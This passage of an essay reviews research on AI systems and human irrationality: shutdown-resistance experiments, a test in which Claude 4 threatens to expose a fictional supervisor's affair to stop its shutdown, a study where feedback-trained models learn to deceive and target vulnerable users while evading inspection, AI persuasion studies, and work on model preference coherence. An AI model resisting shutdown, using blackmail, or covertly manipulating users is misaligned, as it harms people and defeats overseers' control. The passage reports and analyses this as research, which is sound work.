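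Most of the resistance seems to have come from conflicting instructions, since the models had a task to finish and no clear statement that stopping mattered more. This suggests that they weren't acting out of contempt for human judgement, but it is less reassuring about safety, because people will not always foresee which instruction they need to give. The models also had little at stake in the maths problems they were solving, so the results are a poor guide to what a machine would do to protect a plan it cared about. In a different test, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. A perfectly rational supervisor would have had the same reason to give in.

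### Learning to exploit people

Machines can learn to exploit human habits without any theory of them. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed this in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020). In one of their games, people repeatedly chose between two squares while a program decided which squares would give a reward. The program had to assign both squares the same number of rewards over the whole game, yet it got people to choose the one it favoured about 70 per cent of the time. It had trained against a neural network that had learned to imitate human players. One of its strategies was to wait until the player seemed likely to keep choosing the favoured square, then assign rewards to the other square, where the player would probably miss them.

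Williams and Carroll (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn to manipulate people when nobody asks it to. They trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on its customers' thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

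This is the same incentive that would convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but here it affected a trained model. Targeting only vulnerable users also makes the manipulation hard to find. If a model manipulated the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and nobody else, an inspector who read 100 random conversations would expect to see two bad ones, and would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would fall for such tactics or reward them. But it does show that human weakness can shape a model's behaviour through training, before the model has drawn any conclusion about whether people are rational. A more capable model trained in the same way would probably be better at identifying vulnerable users.

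In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting models to supply more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

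In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a skilled human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had helped to choose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The shifts in rating below are relative to those of people who chatted about something else.

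| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. People were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

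These results suggest that information persuades people more than psychological tailoring does, if false claims count as information. It is less clear whether the results show irrationality. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims persuades people more: each claim may add a little support, more claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is plainly a mental shortcut. A careful listener who could not check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour might also move some way towards the speaker's view, though she should allow for the speaker having chosen which claims to make. Better reasoning alone would not make up for her lack of time and knowledge.

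The AI could also change what people did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. On political issues, among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

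The researchers instructed these models to persuade people, so the experiments show what an AI could do if it had a motive to persuade. The argument must establish that motive separately, because human weakness cannot supply it. A superintelligent system could probably persuade people more effectively than these models did, since it might find methods that work better than sheer volume. The fading of the effects limits what an AI can achieve in a single conversation, but it is a much weaker limit on an assistant that someone talks to every day.

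### Coherence in the models themselves

The argument from human irrationality contrasts inconsistent people with a rational machine. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this view. The researchers had models make many choices between outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for them. As models became more capable, their choices became more consistent, which the researchers interpret as the emergence of value systems that nobody designed.

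A utility function can fit a model's choices well without fully describing its preferences. When a model must always pick one of two options, its answers do not show whether it is indifferent between them or unable to rank them, as the job seeker was with Lisbon and Oslo. A utility function would give both options the same value in either case. The choices may also be consistent only while the questions keep the same form.

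*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between cheaper and better versions of 100 products, after adding a sentence that suggested either pleasure or practicality. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the better version after a sentence suggesting pleasure. Some of these sentences could be legitimate reasons, since a person looking for an upgrade presumably cares more about quality. The effect of payment method is harder to defend. Models were 36 per cent more likely to choose the better version when the buyer paid with a gift card instead of from a bank account, even though the buyer kept any unspent money in both cases.

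Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and reasoning step by step sometimes made models more sensitive. Still, every model whose sensitivity the researchers could measure preferred lower prices and higher quality whatever the added sentence was, so the choices were not random. A model can therefore have orderly preferences within each context and still change its choice when the context changes, as people do in the disease problem. This is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found, but it makes "the model's utility function" less definite than it sounds.

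Reasoning helps more when there is something to calculate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering comply more often with axioms of rational choice, across different sizes and makers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a simple four-parameter formula to models' choices between gambles. The formula predicted reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, but conversational models' choices considerably less well. Predictability is a step towards the stable preferences that expected utility theory describes, but predictable choices can still be irrational, as when someone always overestimates small chances.

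Models seem to have picked up many of their errors from people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) notes that models reading a description of a gamble give too much weight to unlikely outcomes, as people do. It argues that models copy human biases even from texts that identify them as biases. If so, the scientific literature on irrationality may be making models more irrational. A model could then know that people are mistaken to avoid flying after a crash, and still make the same mistake when advising someone how to travel.

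A superintelligent system would not necessarily keep these faults. Its makers would have strong reason to remove those that led to bad forecasts or failed plans, but they might have less reason to remove human-like preferences. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as forecasts, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. It conjectures that training on human feedback is partly responsible. Better judgement about facts has not displaced human attitudes to risk and reward in these models, as we would expect if intelligence and goals can vary separately. Training towards different preferences might therefore produce a machine that forecasts just as well but has different goals.
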